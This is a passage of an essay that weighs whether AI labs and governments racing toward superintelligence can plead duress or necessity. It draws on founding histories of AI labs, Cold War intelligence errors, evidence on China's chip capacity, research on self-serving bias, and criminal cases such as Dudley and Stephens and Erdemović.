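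OpenAI's founders easily meet the first test. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counter-offer and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later Musk, who had already urged his colleagues to give the company a strong sense of urgency, wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

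It is less clear that OpenAI's founders foresaw going too fast, though they did expect to build something dangerous. An email OpenAI has published shows that in November 2015 Altman planned to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. He had also publicly praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that rivals in a race may neglect safety. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, answered within the hour that the lab could share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Neither considered whether a second well-funded lab would make the first one hurry.

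The founders probably thought a board could hold back a dangerous system, and in 2015 no one had seen such a board tested against a competitor, so they look careless rather than reckless about the later race. It is hard to judge them more leniently, because Altman had recommended a book that contained the warning.

Anthropic's founders had much more evidence that a new lab could add to the race. They had worked at a lab that began as a counterweight to Google and had watched it become a competitor. They also seem to have foreseen the danger of adding another competitor, because they held back their first Claude model in 2022 partly out of fear that it would speed up the race. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. So the founders can't say that the race surprised them, and have to argue that starting the company was a reasonable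 risk.

Of these founders, Musk had the clearest warning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that described an out-of-control race between AI labs and called for a pause of at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard by then, so founding xAI may have changed less than founding OpenAI did in 2015. Founders who started later could see more of the race they were joining, but they probably did less to create it.

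### Good intentions and late arrivals

Some founders may have had good reason to think they would make the race slower or safer. A forester who checks the forecast and sets a controlled burn to protect a town is not at fault if the wind then changes unpredictably, so on Robinson's view she has no earlier wrong to answer for. Baroness Hale, who sat in *Hasan*, likewise thought the rule about violent associates was not aimed at battered wives, whose reasons for being with a violent man are quite different from a gang member's.

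Anthropic has the best claim to this protection, because its founders expected to lower the risk across the whole industry by setting an example. But the forester's defence depends on what he expected to happen, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. If the founders foresaw this and reasonably expected the benefits to outweigh it, they did nothing wrong in 2021, even if they turned out to be mistaken. If they only hoped the benefits would outweigh it, they are closer to the camper who suspected his muffler was faulty and drove into the forest anyway. Altman's message helps OpenAI less, because he wanted a different winner and didn't propose to slow anything down.

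A chief executive who took over a lab in 2026 couldn't be blamed for starting the race, and section 35 would not count her as having "caused the danger". But she would have accepted the job knowing what pressure came with it, so under a rule like the one in *Hasan* she couldn't use that pressure as an excuse. The same goes for a senior researcher who could have worked elsewhere. Someone who joined in 2016 may not have known what was coming, but Lord Bingham's words "or remains" would apply to her if she stayed after finding out.

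Private firms started the race, and governments joined later. A state that found its own companies and a rival's already competing to build superintelligence could fairly say that it had not chosen the situation. That defence weakens as the state takes part. The United States has refused a slowdown and allowed advanced chips to go to China, and under article 25 a state that has contributed to its predicament can't plead necessity. China's leaders can point out that American companies started first, but they can't claim that anyone forced them to join.

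### Each release as a new beginning

A lab keeps helping to create its predicament after its founding, which weakens any objection from founders that 2015 is a long time ago. When it releases a stronger model, its rivals hurry to match it, and the lab then cites their progress as a reason to train the next one. Each release is a response to one emergency and part of the cause of the next, so Robinson's method has to be applied again each time.

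Suppose every release has an 80% chance of provoking a reply that leads the lab to release again. One release then leads, on average, to four more, so a lab that weighs only the danger of the model it is about to release leaves out most of what its decision is likely to cause. The camper in the fire example would face the same problem on a windy day, when the firebreak itself might spread and force him to burn another field beyond it. He may still have to burn the first field, but he must take the possible loss of the second into account when he decides.

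For most of the people now running labs, their current decisions matter more than the founding. They can't undo what was done in 2015, and some of them weren't there. But they do decide when to release a model, how prominently to announce it and how much of the method to publish, and by now nobody in the industry can claim not to know how rivals will react.

### What the founders still owe

Robinson would excuse a person for what she does under duress but blame her for the earlier act that put her in that position. For a founder, this is much the same as losing the excuse. We excuse people under duress partly because they had no fair chance to avoid doing wrong, and a founder who could have foreseen the pressure had that chance when she decided whether to start the company.

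A founder who helped create the predicament may also have to put up with more than other people would. Section 35 expects someone who caused a danger to bear it where that is reasonable. If burning the camper's own field would stop the fire just as well, he has to burn it instead of his neighbour's. The founder should likewise be readier than a newcomer to sacrifice revenue, shares or her lab's lead before she exposes the public to more risk. German civil law applies a similar idea to property. Section 228 of the Civil Code (translated by LawEuro, 2021) allows a person to destroy someone else's property if it threatens him, as when he kills a neighbour's attacking dog. If he caused the danger, for instance by provoking the dog, the act is still lawful but he has to pay for the damage.

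A developer's fault in creating a predicament doesn't change which option is least bad for everyone else. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe would have been 12% if she had never founded her lab. The lab then drew a careless rival into the race, so the risk is now 20% if she stops and 18% if she continues. If those figures are right, and no agreement or other safer course is available, she should continue, even though critics may feel that her role in causing the danger disqualifies her. Stopping would expose the public to another two percentage points of risk because of something she did. She is still responsible for the six-point increase from 12% to 18%.

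## Mistaken and self-serving beliefs about rivals

A developer who says that a careless rival leaves her no good option may be wrong about the rival, which may be years behind or have no interest in building the system she fears. Lawyers use the term putative duress for a plea based on a threat that the person believed in but that did not exist. If a robber forced someone to drive the getaway car at gunpoint and the gun was a toy, the driver was never in danger, but few people would blame her for driving. They would be less forgiving if she had noticed a sign that the gun was a toy, such as a price tag, and chosen not to look closely.

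### Genuine and reasonable belief

In February 2000 a group of Afghans hijacked an airliner and took it to Stansted, near London. They said this was their only way to escape death or serious injury at the hands of the Taliban. The trial judge ruled that they needed evidence of a danger that was or might have been real, not just a belief in one, and the jury convicted them. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions, holding that the hijackers needed only a reasonable belief that they faced an imminent threat (LCCSA, *R v S & ORS (2003)*).

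The court followed *Regina v Graham (Paul)* (1981), which applies the test of reasonable firmness to whatever the defendant "reasonably believed" the threatener had said or done. At Aytach Hasan's trial, the judge asked the jury only whether Hasan "genuinely believed", rightly or wrongly, that his family would be harmed. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham thought this too generous to the defendant and said that the belief had to be reasonable as well as genuine.

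Other rules partly excuse an honest but careless mistake. Under section 35 of the German Criminal Code, a person who acts on a mistaken belief in circumstances that would excuse her is punished only if she could have avoided the mistake, and even then the court must reduce her sentence. In California, someone who kills in the honest but unreasonable belief that she has to defend herself is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. These rules seem closer to ordinary moral judgment. A lab leader who sincerely fears a rival but has never checked whether the fear is justified is still to blame, but less so than one who doesn't care whether it is justified.

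How carefully we can expect someone to check her beliefs about a threat depends on how much time she has and who will suffer if she is wrong. A getaway driver forced to drive at gunpoint can't ask to inspect the gun, but a lab leader can spend months studying her rivals. Most of the people the lab leader endangers also have no say in what she concludes.

A mistaken belief gives less support to a plea of lesser evil, because believing that a rival is dangerous doesn't make racing safer. At best, the belief makes the lab's decision reasonable on the evidence it had, as John's was when he mistook his wife for a burglar.

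### Four ways to be wrong about a rival

The belief that a rival leaves a lab no choice but to race usually combines four beliefs about the rival: that it is trying to build the dangerous system, that it can, that it would be less careful than the lab, and that it would continue even if the lab held back.

It is easy to mistake a competitor's aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI only if its main motive in developing AI is to reach AGI before others. A country that builds AI quickly for its factories and hospitals is a serious commercial competitor, but it isn't racing in this sense. A competitor's ability is easier to check than its aims because chips and data centres leave traces, although it may use them more efficiently than expected.

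A lab may conclude that a rival is reckless simply because it can't see the rival's precautions. It knows about its own safety meetings, abandoned experiments and worried messages, but what it sees of the rival is mostly products.

A lab's mistake about how its rival would respond to restraint is the hardest to discover, because if the lab provokes the rival into speeding up, it will take the rival's speed as proof that it was right about the rival.

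If a lab leader is 80% confident of each of the four beliefs, and the beliefs are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. The beliefs are probably related, so the chance could be higher. Someone who is fairly sure of each belief can still easily be too sure that all four are true, although even a 41% chance of a catastrophe would be worth guarding against.

### The German bomb

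Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German War Office began to support uranium research the following year. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a history of the wartime intelligence effort, the German and American programmes still looked about even in late 1940. Then a German physicist wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for reactors, and by mid-1941 his colleagues had become pessimistic about building any nuclear weapon. They made comparatively little progress from about 1942. The Allies knew almost none of this, but they did know that Germany had uranium and wanted heavy water from Norway, which it needed for its reactor experiments.

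The fear of a German bomb overestimated Germany's ability, but it was reasonable in 1941, because even an unlikely Nazi bomb was worth guarding against. It is harder to say when the fear stopped being reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) quotes a history of the war according to which the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and the Americans by the summer of 1944. In late November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found strong evidence that the German project had never got beyond research and development. The United States tested its own bomb eight months later, after Germany had surrendered.

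Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944. In a 1998 interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Rotblat said he soon saw that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded. He reasoned that if the Americans needed such an enormous effort with their industry intact, Germany was unlikely to succeed in the middle of a losing war. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed until he learned at the end of the year that Germany had abandoned its project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

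Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, yet they carried on. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

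Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out of the project, because he had kept his Polish citizenship and the head of the British team wanted to remove its non-British members. That makes Rotblat less of a hero, but his colleagues' reasons for staying are just as revealing. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein writes that the project's aim shifted gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon.

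Saving lives in the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a different reason and needed its own defence. Similarly, if a lab cites China now but would cite another rival or the cures its models might discover if China dropped out, it would need to defend that new reason separately.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 within a few years. President Eisenhower doubted this, partly because spy plane photographs showed few launch sites, but he couldn't reveal the photographs. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

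In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. That September, after new satellite photographs, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, dissented with a much higher estimate. The real figure was probably about four, so the gap was in America's favour.

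The correction did not stop the build-up. In March 1961, weeks after McNamara's briefing, Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up at the time was partly a reaction to the American one.

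Unlike the fear of a German bomb, this fear benefited a domestic group. Rendall and colleagues observe that groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. The Air Force may have been sincere, but it had more to gain from a high estimate than a low one.

### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the programme and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

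Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also secretly continuing their biological weapons programme. He visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found them derelict or converted to other uses. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report that an American programme existed. He left for the United States the following year.

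The belief was only one reason for the programme. Generals also wanted the weapons, and scientists wanted the funding. American intelligence may have contributed to the Soviets' mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote that it had used a double agent to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. But the Soviet leadership could have found out more before building an arsenal on this suspicion, and its treaty violations gave it a strong reason to avoid inspections.

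Here the rival really had held back, but its restraint did not change the other side's mind. The treaty had no inspection system, so neither government could reliably reassure the other. A lab that slows down quietly may have the same problem, because a rival that can't see its restraint has no reason to copy it.

### China's aims and capacity

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't publicly act as though it is trying to get there first. Public behaviour alone is weak evidence, as the Soviet programme shows. But Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their strongest models, which would be odd if the state expected a decisive advantage from keeping them to itself. China could change that policy, and Rendall and colleagues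 think it may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that a race is under way.

China is also short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's figures for record-holding sites, Horinger in August 2026 was about as big as the world's largest data centre had been two years earlier. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

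The shortage goes well beyond one site. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory to build into chips as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two advantages puts the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at roughly half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and one percent in 2028.

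Some of this depends on American decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

The best evidence on the other side is what Chinese developers have achieved with so few chips. Their strongest open models trail the leading American systems by months rather than years. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that treats those calls as a bid for dominance, reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is more than the American share, but downloads measure popularity, which is partly due to the models being free.

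The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American AI had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

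If the American official is right, the accusation partly undermines the case for racing. Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. A Chinese lab that relied on it would slow down somewhat if American labs did. American labs could also respond by protecting their models better, which doesn't require training more dangerous ones.

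This evidence doesn't show how careful Chinese developers are, and nobody has tested how China would respond to a real American slowdown. A lab can reasonably believe that China would catch up if American labs stopped for several years, but the belief that waiting six months for better safeguards would let China win is much harder to defend. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton notes that experts did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1953, and it arrived almost four years early. That is a good reason to keep watching China closely and to allow a margin for error, but the margin should not grow whenever the evidence is reassuring.

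### Judgments that favour the judge

People can be sincere and still read the evidence in their own favour. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues tested this in the 1990s. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of material from a case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they tried to settle, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing within $5,000. They then bargained for real money, and lost more of it the longer they took.

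The students had good reason to guess accurately, and their opponents never saw the guesses, but those playing the motorcyclist guessed much higher awards than those on the other side. In one experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the material and others afterwards. In another, some students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained.

| Condition | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
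|---|---|---|
| Learned roles before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned roles after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| No list of weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses in own case | $4,674 | 4% |

The first comparison suggests that much of the bias arises while people are reading, because they give more weight to whatever helps their side. Warning people about the bias did not help. Students who read about it expected their opponents to be biased but did not allow for their own bias.

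Experience doesn't seem to remove self-serving bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The districts the union presidents listed paid teachers about $700 a year more, on average, than those the board presidents listed.

The experiment used students bargaining over a few dollars, and nobody has run it on lab leaders. But lab leaders are in the worse of the first two conditions, since they know which side they are on before they read anything about their rivals. If a rival is close behind and careless, they can justify the work they already want to do, protect the value of their shares and see themselves as the people keeping everyone safe. Jacob Coxon's remark about paranoia at Anthropic fits this pattern, though it is one former employee's impression.

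Bias affects whether a belief is reasonable, even if the belief is true. The motorcyclist may deserve the larger award, and a rival may be as reckless as the lab says. But the bias is well known and people can counter it, so a leader who takes no precautions has made the kind of avoidable mistake that German law would punish less severely but would not excuse.

### Inquiry by someone with a stake

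The easiest precaution is the one that worked in the experiment. Before citing a rival as a reason to race, a lab leader could write down the best case that the rival is behind, careful or willing to slow down, and show it to people who know the evidence and would tell her if she had left something out.

She should also ask for an assessment from people who gain nothing from the answer. This rules out her investors and probably her policy staff, and given the missile gap, she should be cautious about any agency whose budget grows with the threat. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic check the company's own safety practices. A lab could ask similarly independent people to check its claims about rivals, and publish their conclusions even when they are inconvenient.

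Finally, she should decide in advance what would change her mind. She might commit to delaying her next training run by three months if, by a certain date, outside analysts had found no Chinese site above a given size and no Chinese model within six months of her own. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them before the results arrive, because almost any result can look alarming afterwards. She could even take a weak Chinese model as proof that China is hiding a better one.

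Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that China is racing. She expects analysts to find no giant training site 30% of the time if China is racing and 90% of the time if it isn't. If they find none, her estimate should fall to about 33%. That is still high enough to justify watching closely, but she can no longer say that China is probably racing. If her decision to race depended on China probably racing, it should change too. If her estimate stays at 60% whatever the analysts report, she is not relying on their evidence.

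Leaders who do this may find that their fears were right. If the analysts found a Chinese site ten times the size of Horinger, full of chips nobody knew China could make, a leader who had said beforehand that this would worry her would be far more credible than one who had been certain of the threat all along.

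## Why the law mostly refuses these defences for killing

Courts in many countries would refuse a defence to a lab leader whose decision to race counted as killing, even if she were right about her rival and had no safer way to stop it. In England and most other common-law systems, duress is never a defence to murder and necessity almost never is. Some AI developers say their systems could kill everyone, though nobody accuses them of murder. It therefore matters why courts refuse these defences, and whether their reasons also apply to people who only risk killing.

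### A lifeboat, a gang and a firing squad

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and its crew of four took to an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. After twenty days Thomas Dudley, the captain, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was about seventeen and very weak. Edwin Stephens, the mate, had agreed, but the fourth man had not. All three survivors ate the body, and a ship rescued them four days later.

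In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the crew had no appreciable chance of survival unless they killed someone to eat. But according to Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, it also found no greater need to kill the boy, Parker, than any of the men. Coleridge rejected the plea of necessity, asking "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. He also doubted that the killing was necessary, since a ship might have come the next day or never, and in either case Parker would have died for nothing. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

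The defendants in *R v Howe & Bannister* pleaded duress. Howe was 19 and Bannister 20, and both took orders from a violent 35-year-old called Murray. One night they kicked and punched a 17-year-old because Murray said they would get the same treatment if they disobeyed. Another member of the group strangled the boy. The next night Murray told Howe and Bannister to strangle a 19-year-old, and they did. In 1987 the House of Lords held that duress is no defence to murder, either for the person who kills or for someone who helps.

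Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, he and seven others from his unit went to a farm near Pilica, where they learned they were to shoot busloads of Muslim men and boys. By his account he refused, and his commander told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He had a wife and a baby son. The shooting lasted about five hours and killed about 1,200 people. He thought he had killed about seventy of them. *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), a judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY), records that he later refused an order to help kill about 500 more people in a public building. He was able to refuse because three comrades supported him.

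The soldier whose case Rosen and Baron debated pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years. The appeal judges sent the case back because he had not properly understood the charges when he pleaded. They also held, by three votes to two, that duress can't be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead, and new trial judges sentenced him to five years.

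### Victims who would have died anyway

Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, disagreed with the majority about duress. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he argued that international law had no special rule for killing, so the ordinary conditions of duress should apply. One condition is that the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat.

Cassese accepted that someone who kills an innocent person to save himself will rarely, if ever, meet the condition of proportion, because no judge can say that one person's death is a lesser evil than another's. But he thought a firing squad was different, because if Erdemović had refused, the other soldiers would have shot the same prisoners and then him, and his death would have saved nobody. Cassese also imagined a van driver who discovers that he has been taking people to their execution. The killers order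 him to shoot one of his passengers or die, so that he will share their guilt and keep quiet. Cassese doubted that society could reasonably expect the driver to give up his life when the passengers would die anyway.

Judge Ninian Stephen dissented as well. According to the tribunal's summary, *Erdemovic case* (1997), he pointed out that the old English authorities condemned people for killing an innocent person to save themselves, and had never considered a case where the defendant could not have saved the victim.

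This is the closest legal parallel to the claim that a rival would impose the same danger anyway, but it helps the labs little. Cassese's argument depends on the threat to Erdemović as well as the fate of the prisoners. If Erdemović had joined the firing squad for a bonus, he would have had no defence, even if the prisoners were certain to die anyway. A lab leader who stands to lose her company is closer to a soldier who kills for a bonus than to Erdemović.

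Cassese also required it to be "highly probable, if not certain" that others would carry out the killing. He added that a court might find it too speculative to say the victims were bound to die, or might decide that the defendant had not done all he could to save them. Even on a very gloomy estimate, the people whom AI endangers have a good chance of surviving, and a lab that enters the race may reduce it, whereas one more gunman at Pilica made no difference to the prisoners. A lab leader would also have to show that she had tried as hard to refuse as Erdemović did, including by finding others who would refuse with her.

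In their joint opinion for the ICTY (1997), Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, two of the three judges in the majority, called Cassese's exception a "half-way house". They argued that if we excuse Erdemović because ordinary people can't bring themselves to die, we should excuse him even if his death would have saved the prisoners, since that wouldn't make dying any easier. Under the exception, a court would have to convict a father who shot innocent people to save his child, if the victims would otherwise have lived. McDonald and Vohrah thought judges should either allow duress as a defence for killing generally or not allow it at all, and they chose not to allow it.

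This objection shows only that Cassese's exception can't rest on human weakness alone. His second reason was that the soldier's death would be pointless. A person can reasonably think that we may ask someone to die to save others, but not when their death would save no one.

### Equal lives and the demand for heroism

English judges have for centuries defended the bar on excusing killing by arguing that innocent lives have equal worth. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that a man under threat of death "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent". If both lives count equally, he can't claim that saving his own was the lesser evil. But equality alone would not forbid killing one person to save two, so judges have added that nobody has the right to choose who dies. In *Howe*, Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law should let anyone decide that one innocent person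 must die rather than another.

Judges have also worried about what allowing a defence would encourage. In a 1975 case about a killing in Northern Ireland, Lord Simon warned that a gang leader could give his gang immunity by terrorising its members, since each could truthfully say he would have been killed for disobeying. McDonald and Vohrah thought this danger was even greater in war, where officers often threaten soldiers who hesitate to commit atrocities.

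Critics reply that barring these defences punishes people for failing to be heroes. In *State v Goliath* (1972), a South African appeal court reasoned that a court may demand only what it could expect of an average person, and that only heroes deliberately give their lives for others. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that his judges could not promise to meet. McDonald and Vohrah answered that a court can allow for human frailty in sentencing, and in some cases impose no punishment. Cassese objected that a court that convicts a defendant still tells him he should have behaved differently, however light the sentence.

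Cassese seems to be right. It is hard to tell a man both that he is a criminal because he did not let himself be shot for nothing and that nobody expected him to. But if the bar on the defence is too harsh on terrified people, that gives a lab leader no reason to complain, because nobody is asking her to die.

### Where the law allows it

Several legal systems have no such bar. The duress defence in section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code makes no exception for murder, though only a few American states have adopted it without adding one. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, doesn't exclude killing either. Its Article 31 defence covers a person who acts under a threat of imminent death or serious injury, whether the threat comes from other people or from circumstances beyond her control. She must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and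 must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she wants to avoid.

Most continental European codes also allow duress as a defence to any crime in principle. But many require the harm done to be proportionate to the harm avoided, and courts can use this condition to reach the same result as an English court. After the Second World War, a Norwegian court accepted that three policemen would probably have died if they had refused to help execute a countryman for the Nazis, but still refused to acquit them. By contrast, according to Cassese, nobody prosecuted the survivors of the 1816 wreck of the French ship *Méduse* who had killed and eaten their companions on a raft, though the ship's captain was charged with causing the wreck and abandoning the ship.

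The English Court of Appeal allowed a killing in *Re A* (2000), when it let surgeons separate conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. The operation would kill Mary at once, but she depended on Jodie's heart and lungs, and doctors expected both girls to die within about six months without it. The hospital had asked the courts for permission because the parents objected. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence, because Mary was innocently killing her sister. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. He distinguished *Dudley and Stephens* because the sailors could have killed any of the four, whereas the doctors did not have to choose a victim, since only Jodie could survive.

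Six years later, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, took a stricter view. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany had passed a law letting the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to be used as a weapon. The court struck the law down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects if it killed them to save people on the ground. It also held that it made no difference that the passengers would probably die anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it is left.

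The court also doubted that anyone would know enough to give the order. Pilots told it that an interceptor pilot can learn little about what is happening inside another aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims would generally remain guesswork until the end. Such doubts troubled the court less when only hijackers were on board, because they could remove the doubt by turning away or landing. A lab in doubt about its rival is in a worse position than a pilot facing such a plane, because most of the people the lab endangers can do nothing to resolve the doubt.

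The Bundesverfassungsgericht did not decide how criminal courts should treat a minister who gave the order anyway, so although it refused permission in advance, it did not rule out an excuse afterwards. It also left open whether citizens might have to give their lives to stop an attack meant to destroy the whole community, because the law before it dealt with lesser attacks.

### From killing to risking death

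English law bars duress as a defence to murder, attempted murder and apparently some forms of treason, but not to most crimes of risk. In *R v Conway*, two men ran towards a car whose passenger had recently been attacked by a man with a shotgun. The passenger screamed at the driver to go, and he sped away recklessly. The men were plain-clothes police officers, but the Court of Appeal held that the driver could plead duress of circumstances. The bar doesn't cover manslaughter either, so he might have had the same defence even if he had accidentally killed a pedestrian.

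American law draws a less definite line between killing and risking death. The Model Penal Code makes it a crime to endanger someone recklessly, but only if the risk is "substantial and unjustifiable". A defendant therefore needs no special defence to argue that she had good reason to take the risk. But the Code treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. A person who kills someone by firing into a crowded room may be guilty of murder even if she hoped to miss everyone.

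In both systems, the charge may depend on whether someone dies. That is a poor way to judge a gamble with everyone's life, because if the gamble fails there may be no court left to try the case. We have to judge the decision by the risk it imposes when it is made.

One method is to count the risk as a fraction of a killing. Curi and colleagues quote Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is greater than 10%. Ten percent of about 8.2 billion people is 820 million expected deaths. No single lab is answerable for all of these, because the estimate covers AI as a whole. But a lab whose work raised the total risk by one percentage point would be answerable for 82 million expected deaths, and even a hundredth of a point would amount to 820,000.

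There is a case for counting expected deaths in this way. A factory that exposes a million people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal poisoning will probably kill about a hundred of them, and not knowing which hundred does not excuse its owner. The risk from AI is different because, in the case Hubinger describes, either everyone dies or the disaster does not happen. But few people would find a 10% chance of losing everyone more acceptable than the certain loss of 820 million, since humanity would at least recover from losing 820 million.

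Counting a risk of death as a fraction of a killing causes problems when combined with an absolute bar on killing. If everyone alive faced a one-in-a-billion chance of death from some new technology, we would expect it to kill about eight people. A rule against killing eight people, whatever the reason, would then forbid the technology and most other useful things. Anyone who counts risks this way has to give up the absolute bar or exempt small risks from it.

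The alternative is to treat imposing a risk as a wrong of its own, and to ask how large the risk is, what it is for, who agreed to it and what the person did to reduce it. This fits the charge against the labs better, because it leaves them room to justify what they do. But endangerment laws deal with people who wave loaded guns or drive on the pavement, and the Model Penal Code makes reckless endangerment only a misdemeanor. It would be absurd to treat risking eight billion lives as less serious than murdering one cabin boy just because those people might survive. Even if imposing a risk is a separate wrong, it should be more serious, and require stronger reasons to justify it, the more deaths we can expect from it.

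The reasons for the bar on killing apply only partly to racing. Dudley chose Parker as his victim and treated Parker's life as worth less than his own. A lab that risks everyone's lives, including those of its own staff, does neither. But Coleridge also objected to letting the person who would benefit from a killing decide whether it was necessary, and that objection applies fully to a lab that decides for itself that it must race.

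### When refusing could also kill everyone

The bar is hardest to defend when holding back is also likely to kill people. In the earlier example, a careful lab lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% by entering the race, because it removes ten percentage points of danger and adds eight. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the lab prevents 820 million expected deaths and causes 656 million. If an absolute rule against killing applied to those 656 million expected deaths, it would forbid the lab to enter, even though entering would improve everyone's chance of surviving.

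The bar on using these defences for killing protects people like Parker, who gained nothing from his own death. If the *Mignonette*'s crew had all agreed to draw lots, each would have had roughly a three in four chance of living instead of almost none, and many people would judge the killing much less harshly. A lab that really did reduce everyone's risk would be offering each person a similar bargain. So it would be perverse for the bar to settle that lab's case, and the lab should be free to argue that racing is the lesser evil.

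However, the comparison with drawing lots depends on people agreeing to the draw, and nobody has asked the public. It also depends on the figures. Suppose the rival's true risk is 15% instead of 20%, while the lab's is still 10%, each is equally likely to win, and hurry still raises both risks by a fifth. If the lab stays out, the overall risk is 15%. If it enters, the overall risk is the average of 12% and 18%, which is also 15%. If the rival's true risk is any lower, entering puts more lives in danger than staying out. The lab would have to guess the risk from a competitor whose precautions it can't see, much as a German minister would have had to guess what was happening inside an airliner.

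A government could try to rely on a question the Bundesverfassungsgericht left open, about an attack that threatens the whole community. But the judges were considering what citizens might owe their own state, so even an answer in the government's favour would not cover a private company or people in other countries.

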